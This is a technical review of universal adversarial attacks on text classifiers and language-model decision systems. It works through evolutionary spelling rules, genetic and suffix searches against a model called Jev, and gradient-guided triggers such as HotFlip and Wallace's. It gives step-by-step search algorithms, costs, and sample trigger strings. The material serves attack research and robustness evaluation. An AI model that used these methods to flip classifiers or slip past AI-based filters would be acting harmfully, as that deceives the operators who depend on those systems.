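A rule of thirty procedures changed 94% of the texts. Of all the texts, 26% received the maximum of five edits and 68% received one to four, so the average was somewhere between two and four edits per text. A rule made of the thirty most common letter pairs in English would reach the maximum on nearly every sentence of ordinary length. The evolved rule was evidently more selective, which suggests that the accuracy score offset some of utility's bias toward common pairs.

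Evolution did about four times as well as random search, which is good evidence that the scores guide the search towards something useful. It may be learning something fairly simple, though. If words average five letters, a twenty-word review has about 80 adjacent letter pairs inside its words. A procedure whose pair is drawn at random from the 676 possibilities will find 0.12 matches per review on average, and a rule of five such procedures will find about 0.6. Random five-procedure rules therefore leave at least four reviews in ten unchanged, on average. Rules of thirty average about 3.6 matches, so failing to match is less of a problem.

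Part of the advantage, at least for short rules, could therefore come from discovering which letter pairs are common in English. A frequency table would provide that information without querying the classifier. A stricter baseline would sample random procedures in proportion to how often their letter pairs occur in film reviews. If evolution still outperformed this baseline by a wide margin, it would have to be finding pairs that matter specifically to the classifier.

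Li and colleagues call their rules sample agnostic, which is fair because the instructions are the same for every text. Their claim that such rules could turn any text into an adversarial one is too strong for a rule that fails on more than 60% of texts.

The result on the second network is evidence of transfer only if a rule found on the first network also worked on the second without a new search. If each network had its own search, the result would show only that the algorithm works on both. Both networks are convolutional, so even a successful transfer would leave other kinds of classifier untested.

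CAURO needs only the classifier's labels, but it must query the classifier for every modified text. If every rule in every generation runs on all 10,662 sentences, 100 generations take about 1.07 million queries for each rule in the population. An attacker would find it hard to hide that many queries from the owner of a commercial service. Liu and colleagues used at most 50,000 queries for their entire universal search.

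### Which texts the search used

Li and colleagues do not describe splitting the sentences into a search set and a held-out set. Their 38.67% should therefore count as a result on the search set until someone tests the rules on new reviews.

*Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Text Classification*, an abstract by the same three researchers for the Information Processing Society of Japan, gives a clue to how they scored their rules. It reports preliminary results in which a rule fooled the classifier on 28% of 10,000 modified samples. If each sample is a different sentence from the same dataset, they can't all have come from a tenth of the data. Their number is close to 10,022, which is 94% of the dataset's 10,662 sentences.

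The classifier probably trained on most of those sentences. Li and colleagues built on the network in WildML's *Implementing a CNN for Text Classification in TensorFlow*, a tutorial that holds back about 10% of the data and trains on the rest. But the evaluation command in the accompanying repository, dennybritz's *Convolutional Neural Network for Text Classification in Tensorflow* (2015), runs on the full dataset. Anyone who scored a spelling rule this way would have measured its effect mainly on sentences the network had trained on.

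This matters more than the usual selection bias from reporting the best of many candidates on the same texts used to choose it. A flip rate near 39% measured on about ten thousand texts has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so luck in the choice of texts probably adds little to the reported rate.

The effect of testing on training sentences is harder to predict. WildML reports that the network overfits and that its accuracy on held-out sentences reached only about 76%, after some adjustments. An overfitted network tends to be very confident about its training texts, which should make them harder to flip than new reviews, so the true flip rate could be higher than the reported one. But the network may also depend on particular words it memorised from a training sentence, and misspelling one of those could make that sentence easier to flip than a new review. Only a test on held-out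 texts would show which effect is larger.

### Misspelled words or missing words?

The specific letters may matter less to the attack than the rules suggest. The tutorial's network receives each word as its number in a list of nearly 19,000 words. A misspelling such as "fnuny" is normally not on the list, and the numbering function gives every unlisted word the number 0. In a worked example on the blog of the programmer 笨拙的忍者 (2018), 0 stands for unknown words and also fills the empty positions at the end of a short sentence.

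The tutorial pads every sentence with zeros to 59 positions, so a twenty-word review ends in 39 zeros. Because its word list covers every word in the dataset, 0 appears only as padding during training. A misspelling that isn't on the list also becomes 0, and the network receives the same input for "a fnuny film" as for "a funny film" with "funny" blanked out. A swap, a deletion and an insertion all have this effect unless they produce another word on the list, as when "good" becomes "god".

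The published code confirms this only for the tutorial's network. The same thing may have happened in Li and colleagues' experiments, but this is an inference, since they may have changed how their networks handle unknown words. If it did, their rules in effect choose up to five words to remove, and the letter pairs matter only because they determine which words.

The network's structure makes it plausible that removing so few words could flip a label. By default, its filters cover windows of three, four or five neighbouring words, so a word in the middle of a review appears in twelve windows. Pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response, so blanking "brilliant" may remove the strongest evidence for a positive label, though the loss of a word like "the" will usually change little.

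Removal might also work better in one direction than the other. In the worked example, only positive reviews flipped, because the classifier labels a review negative when there are no words to score. If a real network has a similar default, at most half of this balanced dataset can flip, and an overall flip rate of 38.67% would mean that more than three quarters of the vulnerable half flipped. Separate flip rates for positive and negative reviews would show such an imbalance.

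An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing each word that a rule misspells with the unknown-word token and comparing the flip rates. Equal rates would mean that the misspellings only hide words. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen words this way would show how much the search gains by choosing which words to misspell. If hiding words is the whole effect, a spelling corrector that restores "funny" would undo it, and a classifier that reads characters or pieces of words might be harder to fool, because "fnuny" would still contain some information about the original word.

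## How does an evolutionary search find one phrase for many texts?

A search has to score the small edits in a spelling rule together, because none of them achieves much alone. It can test a complete phrase by itself, so it can keep a population of phrases and give each one its own fitness score. Liu and colleagues built their universal search on Jev this way. Their method grew out of genetic searches that rewrite a single text, such as the one in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018).

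### Evolving one misleading review

Alzantot and colleagues keep a population of 60 versions of the same review, each with a few words replaced. A version's fitness is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. To produce a new version, the algorithm makes one substitution:

1. It picks a word at random, with better odds for words that have many close synonyms, and skips common articles and prepositions.
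2. It finds the eight nearest words in an embedding space adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms, and discards any that are too far away.
3. It uses a language model to rank the rest by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keeps the best four.
4. It queries the classifier with each of the four in place and keeps the one that gives the wrong class the highest probability.

The first generation consists of 60 versions of the original review, each with one such substitution. If the fittest version flips the label, the search ends. Otherwise that version survives unchanged and 59 children replace the others. The algorithm draws two parents for each child, with probability proportional to fitness. At every position, the child takes the word of one parent or the other at random, a step known as crossover. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids",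 a quarter of their children will have both changes on average. Each child then receives one new substitution. The search stops after 20 generations if no version has flipped the label.

Crossover is this simple only because a substitution never changes the number of words, so the tenth word of one version always corresponds to the tenth word of another.

On 1,000 film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, the search succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. On 500 inference pairs it succeeded 70% of the time. The pairs were harder because the search could alter only a quarter of the second sentence, which averages nine words, so it could usually replace only two words. Morris and colleagues include the algorithm in their TextAttack library with the same settings. According to Singh, later attacks on single texts often took their substitute words from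 other sources. One such attack, BAE, takes them from the language model BERT.

Alzantot and colleagues also tried making the same substitutions greedily, one after another, without a population. That fooled the classifier on only 52% of reviews, far fewer than the genetic search, but they don't say how many queries each method used. With their settings, a generation takes up to 240 queries and a full search nearly 5,000, so the genetic search may have done better partly because it tried far more versions.

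### From one text to a batch

None of these substitutions can be reused, because replacing the tenth word with "horrific" makes no sense in another review. A universal search needs a candidate that does not depend on a particular text. Liu and colleagues use a suffix of at most 32 tokens.

To attack a single text, Liu and colleagues score a suffix by the probability of the wrong answer when the suffix follows that text. To find one suffix for a whole dataset, they average this probability over ten texts and give the search a larger budget. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

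Averaging the score over all the texts affects which phrases survive. For example, a phrase might raise the wrong answer's probability to 0.90 on one text and leave it at 0.05 on nine others. A search on the first text alone would succeed as soon as it found this phrase. In the universal search, the phrase scores 0.135 and ranks below one that reaches only 0.30 on every text, even though the second phrase doesn't yet change the classifier's answer on any of them.

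### One generation of the search on Jev

Jev is a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options and writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) calls such models typed decision models. The question defines the task, so one model can do the work of many classifiers. Liu and colleagues turned each of their nine datasets into a yes/no question, such as whether a news item is about sports or whether a patent is about chemistry or metallurgy. They then searched for suffixes that turn a correct "yes" into "no".

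TypeSafe, the company that makes Jev, doesn't publish the model's weights, so a search can use only the probabilities Jev returns. But Jev answers in about 0.3 seconds and costs little, so Liu and colleagues argue that an attack should generate candidates faster than Jev can score them. Having a language model write each candidate would be too slow, so they use random word edits.

Every search on the nine datasets starts from the same hand-written phrase of seven tokens. From then on, each generation has four steps:

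1. The algorithm picks parents from the elites, the 16 best phrases so far. A phrase's chance of selection falls linearly with its rank.
2. It makes 64 new phrases by applying one to three random edits to the parents.
3. It queries Jev with each new phrase on all ten texts, which takes 640 queries.
4. It ranks the new phrases together with the old elites and keeps the best 16.

If the selection weights run from 16 for the best elite down to 1 for the last, the best elite will be the parent of seven or eight of the 64 new phrases, and the last will have a child about every other generation. The search therefore favors its best phrase but still uses the others.

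The algorithm draws each edit from eight kinds, with these probabilities. Punctuation marks count as words.

| Edit | Probability |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with one from the vocabulary | 24% |
| Delete a word | 22% |
| Insert a word from the vocabulary | 14% |
| Delete a run of two to five words | 10% |
| Combine the phrase with another elite | 10% |
| Swap two words | 8% |
| Insert a random string of characters | 8% |
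| Copy a run of one to five words to another place | 4% |

Deletions remove slightly more words than the other edits add, so phrases tend to shrink unless the longer ones score better.

The vocabulary has only about 110 entries. It contains words about instructions and answers, words for framing a question, punctuation, and the words of the starting phrase, but none of the banned subject words. These entries still allow about 2.6 × 10²⁰ ten-word phrases, and a universal search tests at most 5,000 of them.

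A search that makes only small edits can get stuck on a phrase that every small edit makes worse. To escape, the algorithm applies one more edit to each child after every ten generations without a new best phrase. A full universal search lasts about 78 generations, so a long stall can add several edits. Most of the resulting phrases will be poor, but a single better one is enough to end the stall.

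### Ranking, confirming and shortening

The algorithm ranks phrases lexicographically, by four criteria in this order:

1. whether the mean probability of the wrong answer exceeds 0.5
2. that probability minus 0.0025 for each token
3. the mean probability of the wrong answer under three other versions of the question
4. brevity.

The penalty is mild: a phrase of the maximum length loses 0.08. Three invented candidates show how the first two criteria interact.

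| Candidate | Tokens | Mean probability | After the penalty | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.51 | 0.435 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0.48 | 0.460 | 2 |
| C | 28 | 0.50 | 0.430 | 3 |

B ranks above C because C's 20 extra tokens outweigh its slightly higher probability. A ranks first because it has crossed the threshold, even though it would lose to B on the second criterion. A Pareto selection like that of Mathai and colleagues would keep all three, because each is shorter or more effective than each of the others. Liu and colleagues need a strict order because they return a single phrase.

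The third criterion uses answers that the search already collects. Each request presents the same question to Jev in four versions, as a yes/no statement and as a choice between two options, each with and without a warning that the text is untrusted. Only the yes/no version without the warning counts towards fitness, and the other three break ties. Ties occur because Jev's interface rounds probabilities to 0.01. For example, in a search on one text, a phrase that is four tokens longer than another and scores 0.01 higher ties exactly with the shorter one.

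A new best phrase that crosses 0.5 must also pass three repeat measurements, because Jev's scores are noisy. Elites otherwise keep the score from their first measurement. A phrase that crossed 0.5 by luck can therefore fail the repeat measurements but still rank near the top and produce many children.

The algorithm then tries to shorten an accepted phrase by deleting each word in turn, from right to left. It keeps a deletion if one further measurement stays above 0.5. Any one of these measurements could be high by chance, so the shortened phrase must also pass the three-query confirmation. If it fails, the search returns the longer version. Shortening makes the phrase less conspicuous, but it can also use up its margin above the threshold.

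### What the nine searches found

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues drew ten texts for the universal search, 30 held-out texts (24 for one dataset) and 20 targets for per-text searches, with no overlap. They counted a held-out text as flipped if Jev gave the wrong answer on most of ten queries.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Candidates used | Held-out texts flipped by one phrase | Targets flipped by per-text search |
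|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 15 | 2,003 | 57% | 65% |
| News items | 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 30% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 66 | 3,217 | 63% | 5% |
| Questions and answers from a web forum | 86 | 3,745 | 33% | 45% |
| Patent abstracts | 109 | 3,477 | 67% | 30% |
| Abstracts of research papers | 261 | 5,000 | 10% | 40% |
| Newsgroup posts | 283 | 2,969 | 42% | 55% |
| Court decisions | 2,163 | 3,034 | 57% | 15% |
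| Full research papers | 2,831 | 4,782 | 50% | 5% |

The overall flip rate of 43% has a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 49%. None of the neutral note, the starting phrase, or five fixed commands to give the wrong answer flipped any held-out text, so the effect comes from the search. When Liu and colleagues queried Jev again with the same phrases and texts, 122 texts flipped instead of 114, which gives an idea of how much Jev's randomness affects the count.

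On a tenth task, deciding whether an email mentions a machine learning course, one phrase flipped the classifier's decision on 14 of 30 held-out emails. The phrase the search started from already flipped two of those, so the search helped here too, but it began with some advantage.

The interval of 37% to 49% treats the 264 texts as independent. It describes how precisely Liu and colleagues measured these nine phrases, whose success ranged from 10% to 67%, but it is too narrow to forecast the result on a tenth dataset. Treating the nine datasets as the sample gives roughly 27% to 60%. This wider interval still omits variation between searches, because each dataset had only one universal search and a second might have found a better or worse phrase.

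The stopping rule also helps explain why the total is near one half. Seven of the nine searches stopped early because their phrase had crossed a mean probability of 0.5 and passed confirmation. On the held-out texts of those seven datasets, the mean probability of the wrong answer averaged 0.51. The phrases therefore lost almost nothing on new texts, which is a good result for a search on ten texts. But a phrase with a mean near 0.5 will often flip about half the texts, and the algorithm doesn't continue searching for a better one. The seven searches left between 218 and 2,997 candidates of their budget unused. They would probably have found phrases that flip more than 43% if they had continued.

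The other two searches, on news items and abstracts, tried all 5,000 candidates without crossing the threshold, and their phrases flipped only three texts in thirty. The per-text searches flipped 30% and 40% of the targets in those datasets, so many texts were individually vulnerable, but the search didn't find a phrase that worked on ten of them at once.

### What a reusable phrase costs

Liu and colleagues measured a speed of about 65,000 queries an hour on emails. At that speed, a universal search that uses its full 50,000 queries takes around 46 minutes, while a full per-text search takes about two minutes.

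These are upper limits, because both kinds of search stop when they succeed. The nine universal searches used 33,227 candidates in total, or about 37,000 queries per dataset. Money spent is a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues paid about $27 for the nine universal searches and about $25 for the 180 per-text searches. That comes to $3 per reusable phrase and 14 cents per text attacked separately, or 43 cents for each of the 58 texts that flipped.

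At those prices, a phrase costs less per flip than separate searches once it has flipped seven texts, which takes about 16 texts at the average flip rate. For a thousand texts, separate searches would cost about $140 and flip about 320, while one phrase would still cost $3 and flip about 430.

The averages don't show when the phrase is a poor choice. A phrase that works on a tenth of news items is little help to someone who needs to flip the classifier's label for one particular item. Per-text search is better in that case, although it would make sense to try the existing phrase first, since that takes a single query.

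Random word edits also use many more queries than some alternatives. Liu and colleagues' successful per-text searches on the nine datasets needed a median of 1,380 queries. The attack in *JevBreak* (2026), which assembles its text from prepared components, needed a median of 17 to 72, depending on the model. In *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026), Wang, Chi and Jiang had a language model write comments on each text and flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions with at most 100 queries per text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they allowed up to ten comments of 400 characters, far more than 32 tokens, and used other datasets. Still, it suggests that the evolutionary search is inexpensive mainly because each query to Jev costs little. On a slow or expensive model, better candidates would be worth the time it takes to write them.

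The same search would be harder to run on a model that returns only a label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that does this for single texts. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label is wrong, restores original words where doing so keeps the label wrong, and then starts a genetic search. A universal version would have to start with a phrase that already flips the labels of many texts, unlike the starting phrase of Liu and colleagues.

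### How much depends on the set-up

Liu and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with two simpler ones on three emails, attacking each email separately with 1,500 queries. Random edits to the starting phrase, made without using Jev's answers, never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best phrase and edits that, changed Jev's answer on one email. The evolutionary search also changed the answer on that email but took slightly longer. On the other two emails, the evolutionary search raised the probability of the wrong answer to 0.48, while hill climbing raised it to only 0.25 and 0.26.

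Random edits failed, which is convincing evidence that feedback from Jev matters. The evidence for keeping 16 elites and combining them is much weaker, since it consists of two near misses. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for universal phrases, so hill climbing might do almost as well on a batch of texts, or considerably worse.

The starting phrase probably matters more. Liu and colleagues first ran 16 per-text searches on emails, starting from two hand-written phrases, and five succeeded. They then wrote four more phrases in the forms those searches had converged on, and six of the next 12 searches succeeded. The best of the four phrases worked in all three of its searches and became the starting phrase for all nine datasets. The universal searches therefore built on 28 earlier searches, which took 47,183 queries, nearly as many as one full universal search. Those earlier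 searches cost $2.48 in total, which hardly changes the cost comparison. But five of the nine final phrases keep the complete frame of the starting phrase, so it is unclear how well the same algorithm would do from an arbitrary one.

The choice of starting phrase didn't contaminate the held-out results, because the emails are not part of the nine datasets. But that choice does limit what the results show about Jev, and so does the vocabulary. Apart from the random character strings, Liu and colleagues filled it with words about answers, labels and questions. Their search therefore could not have found a phrase made of surnames or everyday nouns, like some of the triggers Wallace and colleagues found with gradients, even if Jev were more vulnerable to one.

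The experiments attacked only texts for which Jev had correctly answered "yes" with a probability of at least 0.8. They show that a phrase can make Jev miss a subject that is present, but they did not test whether a phrase can make it report a subject that is absent, which could be easier or harder.

The results also come from one version of one company's model, Jev 1.13. Version 1.14 was in use by November 2026, and *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) found that its average score was half a point higher, though it did slightly worse on some kinds of task. After a small update, a phrase tuned to sit just above a threshold could easily stop working or start working better.

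Other companies now sell or publish models of the same type. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) sent Jev's requests unchanged to models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft, and each was in the same performance group as Jev on 37 to 41 of 45 test sets. Models that perform similarly can still differ in how easily they are fooled. In *JevBreak*, the attack's success rate differed by about 20 percentage points between models with nearly identical accuracy, and ranged from 32% to 99% across all seven models. Wang and colleagues flipped 47% to 67% of the correct decisions of five other models, compared with 34.7% for Jev. Both attacks searched for new text for each input, so neither study tested universal phrases. If anything, the results suggest that Jev is one of the harder models to fool, and that a universal search on some of its competitors might flip more than 43%.

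## How do gradients guide the search?

The evolutionary search on Jev can test an edit only by querying the model, so it uses many queries on random changes that make the phrase worse. Someone with the model's weights can avoid much of this waste by using gradients. A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of putting each word in the vocabulary at a given position in the phrase, so the search has to test only the few most promising words.

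### Estimating every swap at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed this shortcut in *HotFlip* to attack single texts. They wanted to find the character swap that would most increase the loss of a classifier that reads news items character by character. With an alphabet of 70 characters, a 200-character item allows 13,800 swaps, and testing them all means running the classifier 13,800 times.

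Instead of running the classifier on every possible letter swap, HotFlip estimates each swap's effect from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient. The gradient contains a number for every entry in each letter's one-hot vector, including the zeros for letters that aren't there. Changing *a* to *b* turns the 1 for *a* into a 0 and the 0 for *b* into a 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the gradient's number for *b* minus its number for *a*. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because each shifts the rest of the word by one place.

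To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each one and used beam search, which here kept the ten best partial solutions instead of one. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the news items, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. With the threshold at 50% confidence, it needed to change 4.18% of the characters on average.

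Replacing whole words was much harder. On film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they never swapped common function words. With one or two swaps they could fool the classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. The gradient can rank every word in the vocabulary, but this helps little if hardly any of them may replace a word like "good". A trigger avoids this problem because it doesn't replace anything in the review.

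### Why the score is a dot product

Wallace and colleagues applied HotFlip's estimate to the words of a trigger. Let *e* be the embedding of the current word at one position in the trigger, *e*′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to *e*. The first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss near *e* as a flat slope:

*L*(*e*′) ≈ *L*(*e*) + (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

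The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The search can rank words by the last term alone because *L*(*e*) is the same for every replacement. *L* is the loss for the target class, so the word with the most negative score is the most promising. This is the same calculation as in HotFlip, because a word's entry in the one-hot gradient equals the dot product of its embedding with *g*.

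In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers. The current word is at (0, 0), its loss is 2, and the gradient is (1, −2).

| Replacement | Embedding | Score | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ledger | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| maple | (−1, 0.2) | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| violin | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.7 | 0.3 | 2.73 |

The score for "violin" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7, so the search proposes it first. But the estimate is exact only for very small moves, and "violin" is far from the current word. The last column assumes that the true loss has an extra term, three times the square of the second number. That term doesn't affect the gradient at (0, 0), but it adds 2.43 to the loss of "violin" and only 0.12 to that of "maple". Choosing "violin" would make the trigger worse, while "maple", ranked second, would cut the loss by almost two thirds. The search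 has to run the model with both words to find the better one.

Such errors are likely to be common among the top-ranked words. In any direction, the score grows in proportion to the distance from the current word, so high-scoring words are often far away, where the estimate is least reliable.

For a universal trigger, *g* is the average gradient over a batch of texts. Suppose two texts have gradients of (3, −2) and (−1, −2), which average to (1, −2). "Maple" scores −3.4 on the first text and +0.6 on the second, so it should help with the first and hurt with the second. "Violin" scores −1.5 and −1.9. The average scores are still −1.4 for "maple" and −1.7 for "violin", and ranking the words by these averages doesn't show which one works more evenly across the texts.

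### The trigger search step by step

For film reviews, the search that Wallace and colleagues used works like this:

1. Put "the the the" in front of every review in a batch.
2. Run the model forward and backward, and average the gradient over the batch for each of the three positions.
3. At each position, score every word in the vocabulary and keep the 20 best.
4. Try each of the 20 words for the first position on the whole batch, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. With that word in place, do the same for the second position and then the third.
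5. Repeat from step 2 with the new trigger and another batch, until the trigger settles.

Wallace and colleagues say that scoring the whole vocabulary with dot products takes less computation than a forward pass in all the models they considered. Most of the computation is in step 4, which takes 60 runs over the batch. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, testing every possible one-word replacement would take about 60,000 runs.

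The search can use more computation on each update by widening the beam or by testing more candidates per position. If it carried the best five partial triggers from each position to the next, step 4 would take 220 runs instead of 60. Wallace and colleagues found that a wider beam helped little or not at all in classification, but that testing more candidates greatly improved the results. Both findings make sense if the gradient often puts a good word on the shortlist but not at the top, and if the words in a sentiment trigger work largely independently of each other.

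The starting words had little effect on the gradient search. Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they started from the token closest to the average of all embeddings instead of from "the", and several random starts ended with similar losses. They concluded that many effective triggers exist. Liu and colleagues' random edits appear to have depended heavily on a good starting phrase. The gradient search depends less on one because its first update can replace "the" with any word in the vocabulary.

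### Three words against a sentiment classifier

Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions while keeping a memory of the words it has already processed. They searched on one part of the dataset and measured accuracy on a separate, held-out part.

| Reviews | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
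| Positive | one word | 86.2% | 46% |
| Positive | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Positive | ten words | 86.2% | 13% |
| Negative | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |

The three-word triggers flipped at least 66% of the correctly classified positive reviews and 73% of the negative ones. Short triggers account for most of the drop in accuracy. A one-word trigger lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, going from one word to three lowers it by another 17, and going from three to ten lowers it by 16 more.

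Arockiaraj and colleagues got accuracy on positive reviews down to 4%, but their triggers could include sentiment words, which Wallace and colleagues had banned.

The method needs a fixed table of embeddings to choose from. ELMo, a network that computes a different vector for a word in each context, has no such table for words, so Wallace and colleagues searched over characters, which have fixed embeddings. The search produced made-up words that a spelling checker would probably catch. Adding the single word "u^{b" reduced the ELMo classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and adding "m&s~" reduced it on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

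The same search also works on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a transformer that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. When they inserted "##purchased another opponent shall testify unless actuarial opponent" in the middle of unfair clauses, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 16.9%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because they also report 80.1% as the model's F1 score on unfair clauses, which takes false alarms into account as well, but the drop is too large for this to change the conclusion.

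The "##" in "##purchased" marks a token that normally continues a word. When Xu and colleagues left such tokens out of the search, the triggers became slightly less effective. Longer triggers worked better, as they did on film reviews, and triggers worked best at the beginning of a clause.

### Taking a step and rounding to a word

A search can also follow the gradient through the embedding space and then round to a real word, as Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019). They start with random words, move each word's embedding a step in the direction that raises the loss for the correct class, and replace the word with the one whose embedding is closest to the result. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. (Their printed formula picks the smallest cosine, and so the least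 similar word, but the explanation beside it makes clear that this is a mistake.) They repeat these steps for one text after another and accept each new word without testing it.

The weak point is the rounding to the nearest word. In the earlier example, the loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (−0.1, 0.2), which is closer to the current word than to any of the three replacements, so the word stays the same. With a step size of 0.5, it moves to (−0.5, 1), where the closest word is "violin".

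With ordinary distance in place of cosine similarity, a little algebra shows how rounding relates to the dot product. For a search that lowers the loss, the closest word is the one that minimises

(*e*′ − *e*) · *g* + |*e*′ − *e*|² ÷ (2 × step size).

The first part is the score from the Taylor expansion, and the second is a penalty for distance. If the step is very small, the penalty outweighs the score and the word never changes. If it is very large, the penalty becomes negligible and the search takes the top-scoring word without checking it. A moderate penalty is reasonable because the estimate is more reliable for nearby words, but the chosen word still needs to be tested. In the example, every step size above about 0.24 leads to "violin" and none leads to "maple". Wallace and colleagues tried this kind of rounding with ordinary distance and found that it converged more slowly than their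 own method.

The attack still greatly reduced accuracy. Behjati and colleagues tested it on three networks that sort news items into four equally common classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The table gives each network's accuracy after the attack added words to the beginning of every item.

| Words added | LSTM | LSTM with averaged outputs | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
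| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Adding five random words reduced accuracy by only 5%, so the search caused nearly all of the effect. A classifier that gives every item the same label gets 25% accuracy, and the added words did make the classifier label most items as science and technology.

Behjati and colleagues emphasise that one word, "abandonware", can reduce accuracy from 93% to 50%, but this holds only for the plain LSTM with the word at the beginning. The word they found for the end reduced accuracy only to 88.7%, and the one for the middle only to 92%. The three-word result is stronger evidence because it holds for all three networks.

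The longer triggers have a different problem, which is that they can include words that name the target subject. The ten-word one includes "tech", "molten" and "astrobiology". A football report that opens with ten scientific terms is still about football, but Liu and colleagues would have banned words that name the target subject, and it is unclear how well this search would have done without them. Behjati and colleagues also report that one word cut accuracy on film reviews from 91.6% to 44.6%. The starting accuracy is implausibly high for a classifier of that kind on a task with five grades of sentiment, so that result deserves little weight.

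### One vector for every token

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, Gao and Oates (2019) add one short vector to the embedding of every token in every text and skip the rounding. The search follows the gradient of the average loss and shrinks the vector whenever it exceeds a maximum length. They attack BERT, a transformer they trained separately for each task.

On film reviews, a vector of length 0.2 found by the search reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 93.1%. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 49.9%, about the level of guessing. With a maximum length of 0.15, a vector found using a tenth of the film-review training data was as effective as one found using nine tenths.

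Gao and Oates also trained a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary. At a length of 0.2, these lowered accuracy less than the single vector did on all four tasks. The gap was small on film reviews, where they left accuracy at 60.8%, but large on the question-and-sentence task, where they left it at 90.8%. The separate vectors could have matched the single vector by all being copies of it, so they probably did worse because rare words appeared too seldom in the search set for their vectors to become effective.

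The experiment shows that BERT's predictions are sensitive to a small, consistent shift in its embeddings, but the shifted embeddings need not match any real tokens, so it doesn't show that anyone could cause the shift by writing text. Gao and Oates found that, on average, about 84% of a film-review word's five nearest neighbours stayed the same after the shift. They treat this as a sign that the change is imperceptible, but it also suggests that replacing each shifted embedding with the nearest real token would mostly give back the original words.

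To produce real text, they find each word's closest neighbour after the shift and replace one word per sentence. They give five examples from a grammatical acceptability task but no overall success rate. In one, "the bears sniffed" becomes "a bears sniffed", and BERT correctly changes its answer from acceptable to unacceptable. Another is more likely to be a real error. BERT rejects "dana walking and leslie running" but accepts the same words with a comma in place of "and".

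Ebrahimi and colleagues found indirect evidence that shifted embeddings and real edits exploit different weaknesses. Training their news classifier on noisy embeddings reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98% to 87%, whereas training it on text in which HotFlip had changed letters reduced the rate to 69%.

### Learning a suffix for a language model

A language model can act as a zero-shot classifier, which means it classifies text without any training on the task. The user puts the text in a prompt that ends with something like "The answer is:" and compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer as the next words. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) attacked three small models used this way. Liu and colleagues cite its suffixes as a rare case of one phrase that works on several tasks, but note that finding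 them required the model's weights.

Soor and colleagues choose the words only at the end of the search. For each position in the suffix, they learn a score for every token in the vocabulary and turn the scores into weights with a softmax. The model receives a weighted average of all the token embeddings. If "dash" has a weight of 0.7 and "haste" 0.3, the average lies between their embeddings. Because the weights can change smoothly, ordinary gradient steps can improve them. Random noise from the Gumbel distribution makes the search explore different tokens. When training ends, the highest-scoring token at each position becomes part of the suffix. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used this technique to train a model that chooses edits for individual texts.

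A blend may work well even if the real tokens don't. Searches of this type usually lower a setting called the temperature to concentrate the weight on fewer tokens. Soor and colleagues lower it only from 1.0 to 0.9. For two tokens whose scores differ by one, that changes the ratio of their weights from 2.7 to 3.0. Their objective also rewards spreading the weight widely. Unless the scores grow far apart, the model may never process anything close to the final suffix during the search.

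Two other parts of the method probably do less than Soor and colleagues suggest. To correct for the model's existing preference for certain answers, they subtract its loss without the suffix. But that amount doesn't depend on the suffix, so subtracting it affects the search only by changing the balance between different spellings of an answer, such as "yes" and "YES". They also penalise unnatural suffixes, but they compute the penalty on the rounded tokens, and rounding passes no useful gradient back to the scores. The search still produced the unnatural suffix "dash OleDb dangling haste".

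Each suffix had to work on five tasks at once. The table shows how far accuracy fell on Qwen2-1.5B, the model used in the search, when the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Task | Accuracy before | Fall with 4 tokens | Fall with 6 tokens | Fall with 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91% | 17.2 points | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Inference | 83% | 5.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
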